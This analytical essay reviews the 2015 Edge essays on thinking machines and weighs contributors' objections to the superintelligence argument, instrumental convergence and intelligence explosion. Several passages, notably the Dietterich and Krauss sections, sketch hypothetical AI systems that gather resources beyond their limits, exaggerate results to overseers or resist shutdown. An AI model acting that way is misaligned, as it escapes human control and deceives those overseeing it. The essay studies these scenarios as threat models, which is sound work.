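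Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, argues in his Edge answer that evolution built jealousy and the desire for revenge into people, but nobody has designed these emotions into computers. He concludes that it will "never occur to them" to act against us. The writer Nicholas Carr, who posted his answer on his blog Rough Type (2015), also expects no "robot uprising", because he thinks machines will continue to do "the bidding of their human programmers".

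### The missing premise

Pinker, Pagel, Baumeister and Slingerland all separate intelligence from motives, which is the core of the orthogonality thesis. They infer that machines will not want to hurt people. To conclude that people are safe, they must also assume that a machine will do serious harm only if it has a hostile motive. If the instrumental convergence thesis is correct, that assumption is false.

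That half also makes their conclusion harder to defend, since a machine without human ambition may lack human restraint as well.

Most of these contributors said something relevant to the idea that an AI could cause harm without being hostile, but none discussed the reason Omohundro and Bostrom gave for expecting such harm.

| Contributor | What machines lack | Response to harm without hostility |
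|---|---|---|
| Pinker | A primate's wish to dominate | Raises the danger and relies on slow progress and safeguards |
| Raza | Purposes of their own | Relies on people to choose the machine's values |
| Pagel | Self-interest | Blames people who misuse machines or make them compete to survive |
| Schank | Human needs | Doubts that anyone can build a capable enough machine |
| Baumeister | Wants and free will | Does not discuss it |
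| Slingerland | Drives and intentions | Fears the people who make and use AI |

The missing premise is that machines with ordinary goals would seldom seek power on a catastrophic scale. It could be true if Thorstad is right that nobody has established the strong version of instrumental convergence. In that case, the absence of hostile drives would remove much of the danger.

The premise is also reasonable for the machines some contributors had in mind. Kumon and Hagi put Pagel, Schank and the Swiss writer Rolf Dobelli in their largest group (19 entries), for contributors who imagined weak AI, thought it feasible, were optimistic and favoured promoting it. The economist Richard Thaler, also in this group, thought it premature to fear that computers would conquer the world. These contributors are surely right about a program that plans a route or sorts photographs. But Pinker and Slingerland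 allowed that machines might one day match human intelligence, and for such machines the argument from absent drives is not enough on its own.

Other contributors doubted that machines would remain outside evolution. Donald Hoffman expected larger and better-connected computing resources to create niches in which AIs can "reproduce, compete and evolve". Hillis thought that the ambition of thinking machines would be "nuanced with the shadows of evolution". If they are right, machines could acquire the drives that Pinker thought they would lack. The superintelligence argument does not depend on this, since it also applies to a machine designed entirely by people.

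### Bensinger's replies

Bensinger had answered a similar reassurance shortly before newspapers began to print the Edge essays. In MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), he replied to the roboticist Rodney Brooks's blog post "Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat" and to the philosopher John Searle's review of *Superintelligence*. Brooks had argued that AI would not be a threat for centuries, because nobody could make it human enough to be malevolent. Searle had argued that a malicious motive is dangerous only if it is real, and that it cannot be real without consciousness.

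Bensinger thought both had replaced Bostrom's scenario with a Hollywood one, in which a machine becomes more human as it becomes more intelligent, acquires pride or resentment, and rebels. In Bostrom's scenario, a machine becomes better at planning and science, and it carries out whichever actions its planning ranks highest. Bensinger said such a machine need not resemble a human any more than a jet resembles a bird, and would probably end up treating people as resources or competition.

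Bensinger quotes a reply in which Russell states the convergence thesis that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to stay in existence and acquire resources, "not for their own sake, but to succeed in its assigned task". Russell also describes the problem mathematically. If a system controls *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* < *n*, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and people may care about one of those.

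Suppose a machine runs a power station on a river that holds 100 units of water, and each unit it draws produces one unit of electricity. If its objective includes only electricity, it draws all 100 units and leaves the river dry. If the designers also make each of the first 40 units left in the river worth three units of electricity, the machine draws 60 and leaves 40, for a total value of 60 + 120 = 180, compared with 100 for draining the river. It has no feelings about the river in either case, so the fish survive only if the designers include the water in its objective.

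In Pinker's example, human safety is one of the machine's goals, but another goal overrides it. Russell describes a different problem, in which the designers may have left out something they care about, so the machine has no conflicting goals to balance.

In his later selection of Edge essays for MIRI, Bensinger described his post as a response to Brooks with "a short aside" on Pinker's contribution. His case against Brooks works well against Pinker's passage on alpha-male psychology, but less well against Pinker's confidence in safeguards, which does not depend on motives. More relevant to that confidence is Bensinger's argument that safety generally lags behind capability, and that it would be little consolation to learn that general AI was 200 years away if safe general AI was 250 years away. Even if Pinker is right that progress is slow, he may be wrong that there will be enough time.

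Bensinger shows convincingly that Brooks and Searle were answering a different argument from Bostrom's. He gives less support to his own claim that a planning machine would probably treat people as resources.

Shermer (2017) later repeated Pinker's argument and added that a computer that "wants" to turn the world into paperclips must have emotions. A reply in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists disputed his assumption that a superintelligence would need consciousness or emotions to be a threat.

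Part of this dispute is about the word "want". If wanting requires feeling, a machine without feelings does not want paperclips, but it may still choose whichever action produces the most of them. Shermer quotes Pinker, but Pinker's account of motivation as feedback and control does not require feeling, so Shermer needed a stronger claim about motives. Shermer has kept to his general position and reused his Edge title for Skeptic's *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia*, which opens with Yudkowsky's March 2023 warning that superhuman AI would most likely kill everyone. "Protopia" is the writer Kevin Kelly's word for gradual improvement.

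### Krause and Kosko

Krause and Kosko each dismiss a takeover in a sentence or two, without an argument about drives. Krause calls the scenario "laughable" and says Hollywood should be ashamed of such "plain dumb contrivances". Most of his essay is about meaning. He quotes an E. E. Cummings poem about children in spring and doubts that a machine with cameras and microphones will ever go "weee". He grants that machines may handle symbols as well as Shakespeare did, but compares this to kissing through a pane of glass.

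Krause also expects anything that engineers can approach step by step to arrive sooner than many people think. This concession matters because planning may be one of those things, and a machine could carry out a harmful plan without grasping what its symbols mean. Krause worries more about how insurers, drug companies and the military will use AI. That is a serious concern, but it is no reason to think a takeover is impossible.

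Kosko (2015), in *Thinking Machines = Old Algorithms On Faster Computers*, says that machines only turn inputs into outputs, as a calculator's square-root button turns 9 into 3. One of his examples is k-means clustering, which sorts data into groups by repeating two steps. With the numbers 1, 2, 10 and 11 and starting centres at 1 and 2, the algorithm first assigns each number to the nearest centre, which puts 2, 10 and 11 together. It then moves each centre to the average of its group, giving centres at 1 and about 7.7. In the next round, 2 joins 1 and the centres move to 1.5 and 10.5, where they stay.

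Kosko says that k-means and backpropagation, the method that trains neural networks, are special cases of a standard statistical procedure for climbing a "hill of probability". These algorithms consist mainly of additions and multiplications, so he thinks they are unlikely to "suddenly wake up one day and take over the world".

K-means won't wake up, and it is safe because it only produces a list of groups. Simple arithmetic doesn't make a program safe, since a program that plans attacks on computer networks also consists of simple arithmetic. Kosko could have made a real objection by arguing that the algorithms of 2015, like k-means, did not plan or act over long periods. His description of hill climbing fits Russell's concern quite well, because a hill-climbing algorithm goes up whichever hill its designers have defined, even if they defined the wrong one.

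### How self-awareness became the test of danger

Other contributors besides Kosko connected danger with a machine's waking up. Searle reasons that a machine would need consciousness before it could become an enemy, and Baumeister that it would need free will, but the superintelligence argument requires neither. Brockman's questions about the inner lives of machines encouraged the connection. It is also familiar from science fiction, where a machine often becomes aware of itself and then rebels. And people are used to thinking of an enemy as someone who means them harm, so it is natural to suppose that a tool must acquire a mind before it can become an enemy.

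Dobelli (2015), in *Self-Aware AI*, moves from danger to self-awareness without explaining why. He divides AI into "Humanoid" AI, which extends human thinking and serves goals that people set, and "Alien" AI, which people could not understand. He believes only alien AI could take over the planet, and says it would most likely be conscious, "but it need not be". He argues that people cannot build alien AI, because whatever they create will reflect their own goals and values, and that it would therefore have to evolve.

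Dobelli then estimates how long this would take. Human-level thinking took about two billion years to evolve from complex cells, though with a lot of luck it might have taken 10% of that, or 200 million years. He doubts that evolution in silicon would be more than 100 to 1,000 times faster. Dividing 200 million years by those factors gives between 200,000 and two million years, which he puts at "roughly a million".

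By this point, he is estimating when "self-aware Alien AI" will arrive, although he has already said that a dangerous AI need not be conscious. His estimate also assumes that this AI would arise through blind evolution. His only answer to the possibility that a very capable humanoid AI might design an alien one is Orgel's Second Rule, "Evolution is smarter than you are". But designers can sometimes outdo evolution, as they did when they built aircraft faster than any bird.

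Dobelli's humanoid machines are closer to what Omohundro and Bostrom feared. He admits that they may surprise people with "novel solutions", which he says are the last thing we want in most cases, such as navigating nuclear missiles. Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find novel means. If both are right, a more intelligent machine will be more likely to do its job in a way that nobody wanted. Dobelli avoids this conclusion by saying that the solutions will always fit a narrow domain. He also says that when a program becomes too tangled to understand, people can turn it off and write a better one.

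### Whether "caricature" is fair

The word "caricature" is accurate in one sense, because malicious robots are a distorted version of what Bostrom and Omohundro feared. In the same collection, Bostrom (2015) complained in *A Difficult Topic* of a tendency to assimilate complex new ideas "to a familiar cliché". Sam Harris, another contributor, similarly said in a later talk (subtitled by Amara) that people often caricature the concern as a fear that "armies of malicious robots" will attack us. He worried instead that machines might become so competent that even a slight divergence between their goals and ours could destroy us.

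Most of the contributors did not do the distorting, though "caricature" also suggests that they did. In his Edge prompt, Brockman had passed on Hawking's warning without the reasoning behind it, and he also reminded contributors of *2001*, *Her* and the Borg by telling them to forget all three. The publisher Ziyad Marar noted in his Edge answer that speculation about AI had reached a new intensity "in the last few months alone".

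Newspapers treated the subject in much the same way. *El Mundo* introduced its selection of the essays by asking whether people should fear "a future army of humanoids out of control". This introduction cannot have influenced the contributors, who had already written their answers, but it shows what many readers took the issue to be. Bensinger thought that most people had learned from the press that Hawking found AI scary, but not why.

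Nobody had asked the contributors to review Bostrom's book. A psychologist or biologist who explains why a computer will not be jealous or vengeful is correcting a real mistake that many readers were probably making.

The charge is fairer when someone describes what other people believe. Searle was reviewing *Superintelligence*, which contains the argument. Raza wrote that fears of AI assume a machine with purposes like ours, but this was false of Omohundro and Bostrom, whose papers were publicly available. Pagel rejected claims of an "existential threat" without asking what reasons people had for making them. Pinker also attributed an alpha-male psychology to people who worry about AI, but he is harder to fault because he described a machine that could endanger people without hating them and gave reasons for thinking that engineers would prevent it.

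## Essays that doubted machines would become so capable

Other contributors reassured readers by questioning how capable machines could become, or how suddenly. Six gave reasons specific enough to test: the computer scientists Thomas Dietterich and Peter Norvig, the neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the physicists Neil Gershenfeld and Lawrence Krauss. Their objections mostly concern the first premise of the superintelligence argument, that people may build a superintelligence, or the intelligence explosion that many versions of the argument add. Norvig discusses the danger of giving a machine the wrong goals, but none of the six asks whether intelligence brings goals with it, or why a machine with a harmless goal might seek power.

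The first premise gives no date, so an objection defeats the argument only if it shows that superintelligence is impossible, or so unlikely that no one needs to plan for it. If the objection shows only that superintelligence is a long way off, people have more time to solve the other problems.

In his comments that December, Häggström complained that many writers thought an intelligence explosion extremely unlikely, but that hardly anyone except the economist Robin Hanson supported this view with more than slogans. His example was the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose Edge essay compares the explosion to an urban legend and then changes the subject. Häggström had read only a minority of the essays, and his complaint is unfair to at least Dietterich and Norvig.

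### Dietterich's four steps

Dietterich (2015), in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, thinks an explosion would require someone to build a very particular kind of system, which would repeat four steps. People who warn of an intelligence explosion often compare it to a nuclear chain reaction, and he mocks the idea that AI researchers are handling "a kind of Smartonium" that will run away if they pile up enough of it.

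1. The system runs experiments on the world. Outside mathematics and parts of physics, pure reasoning rarely adds to knowledge, which is why physicists built the Large Hadron Collider and engineers test prototypes.
2. It discovers simplifying structures that make hard problems easier to compute.
3. It designs and builds new computing devices and algorithms that use these discoveries.
4. It gives the new devices autonomy and resources, so that they can repeat the process and produce even more powerful "offspring".

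The second step matters because, as far as anyone knows, the computation needed to solve most interesting problems grows exponentially with their size. For example, a driver can visit 10 addresses in about 3.6 million orders and 20 in about 2.4 billion billion, so checking every order to find the shortest route soon becomes impossible. But if all the addresses are on one straight road, the driver can just start at one end and finish at the other, however many there are. An intelligence explosion would require a steady supply of shortcuts like this.

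Dietterich places the danger in the fourth step, which gives the new devices autonomy and resources. The first three steps produce knowledge and designs, which people can study before deciding what to do with them. After the fourth, the process can continue without a human decision. He expects nearly all the offspring to fail, as most new software does at first, but says that with enough reproduction and variation "we cannot rule out the possibility of an intelligence explosion". In 2015 he knew of no system that had carried out the fourth step.

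He considers three ways to prevent an explosion. The shortcuts might run out, but few computer scientists would say their research had reached its limits. Governments could regulate the automated design of computers and algorithms, but such rules would be hard to enforce. He therefore recommends limiting the resources a design system can give to the devices it designs. He thinks this is easy because engineers do it every day when they test new devices.

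Dietterich thus accepts that an explosion is possible. He disagrees with Omohundro and Bostrom mainly about control, the argument's fifth premise. If people can reliably enforce such limits, they can block this route to superintelligence whatever goals the machines have.

But a circuit on a test bench does nothing to get more power than the engineer supplies. If the instrumental convergence thesis is correct, a capable design system might. Suppose a company lets one use 100 processors to find faster chip layouts, and the system predicts that it would find better ones with 1,000. Asking for more would then serve its goal, and so would exaggerating the expected results or running tests on another department's computers. Dietterich dismisses as good material for science fiction the "devious" system that talks people into giving it resources. To complete his case, he would have to show either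 that the system would have no reason to seek more resources, or that the limit on them would hold even if it did.

Omohundro's essay in the same collection comes closest to a reply. The subgoals he describes, self-copying and gaining computing power, would give a design system a reason to carry out Dietterich's fourth step without permission. The limits also depend on people wanting to keep them. In the passage that MIRI reprinted, Bach predicts that every large corporation and government will have to use generally intelligent machines "or be threatened with extinction". A company in that position might give its design system more processors without needing to be persuaded.

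### Whether intelligence is a single power

Norvig (2015), in *Ask Not Can Machines Think, Ask How Machines Fit Into The Mechanisms*, begins by agreeing with pessimists that nobody knows how to build large, complex AI systems safely, but adds that the same is true of large, complex systems without AI. His example is the internal combustion engine, which has served people well but has also brought pollution, political instability over oil and a million deaths a year.

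He treats goals in the same way. A system that chooses whichever action has the best expected outcome will go wrong if its designers "describe the wrong desires". But he notes that the framers of the US Constitution made this kind of error too, and that more than 600,000 people died in the war that led to the 13th Amendment, which corrected it by abolishing slavery. The comparison isn't very reassuring, since a superintelligence might not let people correct its goals at all. MIRI's excerpt leaves this passage out. If it is included, ten of the 65 essays in the count concern the difficulty of giving a machine the right goals, rather than nine.

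Later in the essay, Norvig objects that Good's prediction of an intelligence explosion treats intelligence as "a monolithic superpower". He notes that the smartest people are not always the most successful, and that governments do not always adopt the wisest policies. He had recently spent an hour reading and thinking about the Middle East without finding a solution. He was fairly sure that Bostrom's hypothetical "Speed Superintelligence", which thinks as well as a person but a thousand times faster, would also have failed, even though it would have done about six months of full-time work in that hour.

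He is probably right, because the parties to a conflict may reject every settlement, however well designed. But a machine trying to get a region's oil would not need a settlement that all sides accepted. People with a large advantage in weapons or organisation have often got what they wanted without solving political problems.

Norvig also appeals to computational complexity. For a wide class of problems, he says, nobody will ever have enough computing power, no matter how clever they are. Dietterich starts from the same fact but concludes that a system would have to keep finding shortcuts.

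Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* answers a similar argument by the writer Ramez Naam. The theorems usually concern exact answers in the worst case, and an approximate answer is often good enough. Finding the shortest tour of a set of cities is a standard example of an intractable problem, yet researchers have found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Gwern also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says that such limits might apply to human brains too, and that robots would only need better rules of thumb than ours to defeat humanity. Complexity may therefore limit how well a machine can do a task, but it doesn't prevent the machine from doing it much better than people.

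In *"Turing+" Questions*, Poggio (2015) argues that there is "little reason to fear the sudden appearance" of a superhuman machine, because researchers will have to solve the problems of intelligence one by one. He notes that recognising what an object is and recognising whose face it is seem similar, but involve rather distinct parts of the visual cortex. He also compares "intelligence" to "life", which popular science journals once discussed as a single mystery but biologists now study as many different problems.

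This is an objection to the idea that machines will become so capable suddenly. Poggio does not deny that a machine could still exceed people in every field after researchers had solved enough of the separate problems. He wants safety measures, ethical guidelines and perhaps an international body to monitor the "supralinear risk" of combining the technologies, which may be more dangerous together than the sum of their separate risks. Anyone who accepts this has reason to watch for a machine that combines planning, language and social skill, even if a different laboratory developed each one.

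The philosopher David Chalmers had already replied to doubts that intelligence is a single ability. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) restates the argument for an intelligence explosion so that it doesn't depend on that assumption. The argument instead requires an ability that makes a machine better at creating successors with even more of it. People must be able to build a machine that has more of this ability than they do, and the ability must be linked to others that matter.

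Chalmers uses programming as his example of such an ability. Suppose the first machine is 10% better at it than people are, and each machine writes a successor that is 10% better again. The 49th would be more than 100 times as good as people, since 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107. If skill at science rises with skill at programming, it will eventually rise a long way too. He admits that whether an ability is linked in this way is a substantive question, and he finds the link more plausible for doing science than for being happy.

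An explosion could therefore happen even if Norvig and Poggio are right that intelligence is not one thing. To rule it out, they would have to show either that no ability reinforces itself in this way, or that the abilities that would make a machine dangerous do not improve along with one that does. Skill at making peace in the Middle East may well not improve along with it, but it would be much harder to show the same for skill at breaking into computer networks, because that is closely related to programming.

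### Performance and competence

If abilities are separate, success at one task may be weak evidence of ability at others. Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, thinks people forget this when they see a machine perform one task impressively and assume it has the general competence of a person who could do the same.

Chess programs that run on laptops now rank higher than any human player ever has. But the programs Brooks describes search through enormous numbers of moves and cannot explain why one move is better than another, except that it leaves the opponent with worse options. They do not know that they are playing a game, and they can teach people only by playing against them.

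Brooks's second example is an image-labelling algorithm that correctly identified a baby with a stuffed toy. It located the baby only roughly and had no model of how a baby's eyes and feet fit together, so it could have mislabelled a grotesque collage of body parts as a baby. It would also have been useless for guiding a robot to pick the baby up. Brooks says that inferring runaway AI from results like these is like seeing more efficient car engines and concluding that warp drives are "just around the corner".

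Brooks is describing the systems of 2014, but his warning about extrapolating from one kind of success applies more widely. MIT News reports him making the same point about humanoid robots. The warning weakens one kind of evidence for the first premise but doesn't show that the premise is false. Brooks himself says that "we really have no idea" how hard the remaining research will be, and that many researchers were wrong to think backpropagation had no future. Fears of runaway AI could be poorly supported and still turn out to be correct. In MIRI's January article, Bensinger had already replied to an earlier post by Brooks that great uncertainty about a date is no reason to expect a long wait.

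Chess also raises a difficulty for Brooks, because a program can beat the world champion without knowing what chess is. A machine might likewise outdo people at planning or persuasion without understanding either as people do. Brooks could reply that chess has fixed rules and the world does not. A machine with only narrow skills would fail when it met something as unfamiliar as the collage, and people could try to stop it by putting it in such a situation. His objection would defeat the argument if machines never learned to cope with unfamiliar situations, but if they did learn, it would only postpone the time when the argument applies.

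### Growth that levels off

Gershenfeld (2015), in *Yes, But*, argues from how technologies usually grow. At first, each doubling adds so little that hardly anyone notices. Once the totals become large, there appears to be a revolution, although the growth has been a straight line on a logarithmic scale all along. At about that point growth usually meets its limits, and the curve flattens into an S-shape. Gershenfeld thought this was happening to AI, and that "the extreme hopes and fears" would disappear.

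This could defeat the first premise if the limit were below superintelligence, but the early part of a curve does not show where the limit is. In the invented example below, two technologies start at 1 and initially double every year. One has a ceiling of 1,000 and the other has one of 1,000,000.

| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 32 |
| 10 | 506 | 1,023 |
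| 15 | 970 | 31,728 |

After five years the two technologies are almost indistinguishable. If a superintelligence required a level of 10,000, the first technology would never produce one, while the second would reach that level in its 14th year and only later begin to flatten. Gershenfeld would need a reason to think AI is like the first. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics limit both speed and intelligence, but thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near those limits.

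Gershenfeld's account of AI's progress gives no reason to doubt that machines could become so capable. He says researchers conquered chess by analysing more moves, *Jeopardy!* by storing more facts and translation by accumulating more examples. He concludes that intelligence is probably "a collection of really good hacks". If so, engineers don't need to discover a secret ingredient, and they might surpass human intelligence by adding more hacks.

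A better version of his objection concerns the explosion itself. In the programming example, every machine improved on its predecessor by 10%. Chalmers calls the assumption behind this the proportionality thesis, and says that denying it is perhaps the most promising way to resist his own argument. If the first improvement were 10% and each later one were half the size of the one before, the machines would never become more than about 21% better than the people who started the process.

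Naam made a similar objection more concretely. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only √2 (about 1.4) times as intelligent as the team, or roughly 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern replies that Naam holds resources fixed, whereas a capable system could use more computers and time.

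Philosophers still disagree about these assumptions. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that the case for rapid self-improvement rests on "undersupported growth assumptions" and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom overcomes the reasons for scepticism. If he is right, there may be no intelligence explosion, but the argument's five premises do not depend on one.

Gershenfeld ends by saying that people have always been "simultaneously doomed and about to be saved", from steam trains to nuclear power and biotechnology, and that in each case what saved them was in the details. He agrees that it is prudent to ask whether machines are dangerous. Tallinn draws a more demanding lesson from similar cases, which as he reads them turned out well partly because people took the warnings seriously. In the passage that MIRI reprinted, he says that worries about recombinant DNA and synthetic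 viruses led to treaties and protocols that steered the research, and that thinking machines need at least as much care.

### Krauss's energy estimate

Krauss is the only one of the six who estimates the length of the delay. In *What, Me Worry?*, Krauss (2015) estimates that a computer with the storage and processing capability of the human mind would need more than 10 terawatts of power, within a factor of two of what all of humanity uses. A brain needs about 10 watts, a trillion times less. The amount of computing that a watt can support had been doubling about every three years. At that rate, a computer would take about 40 doublings, or 120 years, to match the brain's efficiency. Krauss doubts that engineers could achieve so many doublings without fundamentally changing how computers work.

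Anders Sandberg replied directly on his blog, in *Energetics of the brain and AI*. He says that efficiency had been doubling every 1.57 years. He also calculates that, at the average energy a computer uses per operation, 10 terawatts would power about 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second. The median of several published estimates for the brain was 10¹⁸, which is 400 times lower.

Krauss's calculation also assumes that the computer must use as little power as a brain. A government or large company could easily run a superintelligence on a million times as much power, or 10 megawatts. The table shows the cumulative effect as each of these three changes is added.

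| Assumption changed | Doublings needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| None (Krauss's figures) | 40 | 120 |
| Efficiency doubles every 1.57 years | 40 | 63 |
| The brain performs 10¹⁸ operations a second | 31 | 49 |
| The computer may use 10 megawatts | 11 | 18 |

None of these figures is a good forecast. Sandberg warns that one can get any answer one wants by choosing how many operations to attribute to the brain. Efficiency might also stop improving, as Krauss suspects. But a machine need not work as a brain does. Sorting a list of a thousand items can take a person an hour, but a computer does it almost at once. In an earlier argument for an intelligence explosion, Muehlhauser (2012) also avoided assuming that a conventional computer could reach human-level intelligence. Chalmers thought the main obstacle was software. If so, more efficient hardware might not bring superintelligence any closer,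 and a lack of such hardware might not be what is delaying it.

Even 120 years would only delay the argument. Krauss says that, practical difficulties aside, he can imagine "no other impediment in principle" to a truly self-aware machine. People who worried about superintelligence did not generally claim that it was near. Bensinger pointed out in MIRI's article that Bostrom thought the experts in a 2013 survey were too confident that human-level AI would arrive early. Their median answer gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2070, and Bostrom thought even a 10% chance that it would not arrive by 2100 might be too low. Tegmark was more impatient with talk of delay. In a passage Häggström quotes, Tegmark says that most of the AI researchers at a recent conference put the odds of human-level AI within our lifetime above 50%.

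Krauss has a separate reason for not worrying about such machines once they exist. He compares working with them to a partnership, which people keep while the benefits outweigh the loss of control and "sever" when they don't. This assumes that people could always leave, but a machine with a reason to avoid shutdown, like the chess robot, might try to stop them.

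## How far the theses had spread by 2015

Bostrom opens his Edge essay by complaining that people form opinions about thinking machines too quickly, and that many senior intellectuals did not yet know the recent work on superintelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) reports an earlier survey of four groups of experts, conducted in 2012 and 2013. It begins with a similar observation, that some people were concerned about superintelligent AI while others ignored it or considered it science fiction.

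Bostrom knew the field well, but he was also recruiting for it, which gave him some reason to describe it as neglected. In his essay, he asks for people with talent in mathematics, theoretical computer science and perhaps philosophy.

Tallinn (2015), in *People Must Take Responsibility For Their Actions*, suggests why the ideas had been slow to spread. He says AI safety has been harder to popularise than bio-safety because people have "rather poor intuitions" about non-human minds. His example of good practice is a Manhattan Project report, LA-602, in which scientists examined whether a nuclear detonation could burn up the atmosphere. That danger is easier to grasp because it can be explained in one sentence, while the superintelligence argument needs several premises, two of them about minds unlike ours.

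### Ties to the research groups

The four organisations that did the most to develop or promote the argument were MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford (which Bostrom directed), the Future of Life Institute, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Of the 65 essays counted, 13 address either thesis, and the table lists their contributors' known ties to these organisations.

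| Contributors | Thesis addressed | Tie to the four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Omohundro | Both | MIRI adviser |
| Russell | Orthogonality | MIRI adviser |
| Yudkowsky | Orthogonality | MIRI co-founder and researcher |
| Wissner-Gross | Both | None known |
| Bach, Helbing, Hillis, Jeffery, Pinker, Schneier | Orthogonality | None known |
| C. Anderson, Lisi, Tracy and Laurin | Instrumental convergence | None known |

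The evidence for these ties is good but imperfect. MIRI named its advisers in November 2015, ten months after the essays appeared. Edge lists each contributor's position but has updated some entries since. Thaler's, for example, includes his 2017 Nobel Prize.

Ten of the 13 essays therefore come from people with no known tie, but this is weak evidence that both theses had spread widely, because most of the ten could have reached their views without reading Bostrom or Omohundro. The separation of intelligence from goals goes back at least to Hume, and Pinker takes his version from the computational theory of mind. Helbing, Hillis, Jeffery and Wissner-Gross address the orthogonality thesis only by suggesting that intelligent machines would develop certain goals.

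The same is true of instrumental convergence. In their Edge essay, Tracy and Laurin cite nobody. They assume that machines will one day control their own access to electricity and bandwidth, and that the machines that survive will be those programmed to increase their own efficiency. From this they infer that machines will compete for resources. Their argument relies on natural selection, which Omohundro's does not need. None of the ten essays states the thesis as Omohundro does.

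Shared names, terms or examples are better evidence that an idea has passed from one person to another. Russell and Yudkowsky both write about paperclips. Bostrom says superintelligence could be "the best thing or the worst thing" in human history, and Tegmark asks in his Edge answer whether thinking machines will be "the best or worst thing". All four men had ties to the groups. Tegmark, for example, had co-founded the Future of Life Institute.

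Several other contributors had ties to the groups. Tallinn had co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark, Aguirre and others, and the Cambridge centre with Rees. Michael Vassar had been president of MIRI when it was called the Singularity Institute. The count includes the essays by Aguirre, Tallinn and Vassar, but they are marked only for premises other than the two theses. So three of the six essays by people with ties address at least one of the theses, compared with ten of the other 59. The difference is large, but six essays are too few to measure it well.

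Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and author, had no known post at any of the groups but had met people who worked on AI safety. In *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?*, Harris (2015) argues that superhuman machines are increasingly likely, because the brain shows that matter can be intelligent and people will keep building better computers. In a podcast transcribed as *Artificial Intelligence*, he says he wrote the essay after returning from an AI conference. He had heard elsewhere that nothing alarming would happen for 50 to 100 years, but people working on safety at the conference expected alarming progress within five to ten.

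This was probably the meeting that Bostrom mentions at the end of his essay, the first large one to plan technical research on AI safety. If so, Harris learned about the subject partly in person, and the argument may have spread as much through meetings as through books then.

### Citations by name

Brockman's prompt used the word "superintelligence" and named Bostrom, so a contributor could repeat either without having read anything on the subject. In the passages that MIRI reprinted from 32 essays by computing professionals, only Russell and Norvig name Bostrom. Russell also names Omohundro, and none of the passages mentions Yudkowsky.

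Russell credits Omohundro, Bostrom "and others" with explaining that misaligned values and increasingly capable machines could together cause problems, perhaps even the end of the species. He goes well beyond the prompt, giving the conclusion of the superintelligence argument and one of its reasons, that a machine's values may differ from ours. But in this passage he leaves out Omohundro's thesis, which explains why such a machine would resist shutdown or gather resources.

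Norvig cites Bostrom only for the fast-thinking "Speed Superintelligence". The phrase does not appear in Edge's prompt, so he evidently knew some of Bostrom's work. Bostrom's book also sets out both theses, and if Norvig had read that far, he left them out for some reason other than not knowing them.

### What silence can show

An essay that doesn't mention a thesis is weak evidence that its author didn't know it, as Bostrom's own contribution shows. He writes that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly "for reasons that I have described elsewhere", then moves on to the research he wants people to do. He states neither the orthogonality thesis nor the instrumental convergence thesis, so under the rule used for the count he would get no mark for goals or means.

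Bostrom, Omohundro, Russell, Tallinn and Yudkowsky certainly knew the instrumental convergence thesis by January 2015, but of the five only Omohundro set it out in his Edge essay. If, for illustration, half of 100 contributors knew the thesis and one in five of those mentioned it, as in this group, ten would have mentioned it.

- Of the 50 who knew it, 10 would mention it and 40 would not.
- All of the 50 who didn't know it would be silent.
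- Of the 90 silent contributors, 40 would know the thesis, or about 44%.

If an essay didn't mention the thesis, the chance that its author knew of it would therefore fall only from 50% to 44%. If nine in ten of those who knew of the thesis had mentioned it, the chance would fall to 9%. The first figure is probably closer to the truth, because people who had worked on the thesis had more reason to mention it than people who had only heard of it.

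Contributors who knew the theses could have left them out because they had about 700 words each and the prompt also asked about the feelings and rights of machines. The founders of DeepMind say on Edge that they had argued for years that AI safety deserved serious thought, and they end by welcoming the time to deal with "the many subtle safety and ethical questions". They don't say what those questions are, but that doesn't show that they couldn't have named any.

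Others wanted to write about something else. In his answer for Edge, the technology writer John Naughton looks forward to a computer that can discuss, as well as an average graduate student could, whether the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of how states arise is really an extreme case of network effects. He thinks this is a long way off, because his dictation software transcribes "Bruno Latour", the name of a French sociologist, as "Banana till". He may therefore not have found a superintelligence's goals a pressing subject, whatever he had read about them.

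Ignorance is still a likely explanation for many of the essays. The specialist literature was small, Bostrom's book was only months old, and most contributors worked in fields where they wouldn't be expected to follow it. But misdescribing the argument is better evidence of ignorance than not mentioning it. Raza, for example, writes that fears of AI assume a machine with purposes like ours, so either he didn't know Bostrom's version of the argument or he chose to answer a more popular one.

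The collection may also make the theses look better known than they were, because Brockman drew on people he knew. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist, disclosed in a newspaper column reproduced by Edge that he was her literary agent, and Rafaeli called many of the contributors his close friends. At least nine of the 192 had a tie to one of the four research groups: Aguirre, Bostrom, Omohundro, Rees, Russell, Tallinn, Tegmark, Vassar and Yudkowsky. A random group of 192 prominent scientists and writers would probably have included fewer.

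### "The Myth of AI"

Two months before the annual question appeared, Edge published a similar discussion. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) responded to news reports that Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk saw AI as a danger. Brockman's introduction named Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and invited comments of up to 500 words. MIRI noted that the exchange was partly a response to Musk and Hawking and partly a discussion of points from Bostrom's book.

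Lanier says little about those points in his own talk. He summarises the usual worry as machines becoming smart, taking over and destroying us, and links it to the Frankenstein myth, but he doesn't explain why anyone might expect this to happen. His main concern is that treating programs as independent beings hides the people behind them. Automatic translation, for example, depends on fresh examples from millions of human translators, who receive no payment for them. He concludes that the greatest threat from AI probably comes from its "not actually existing". This is a serious argument about work and pay, but it doesn't address the danger of a capable machine with the wrong goal.

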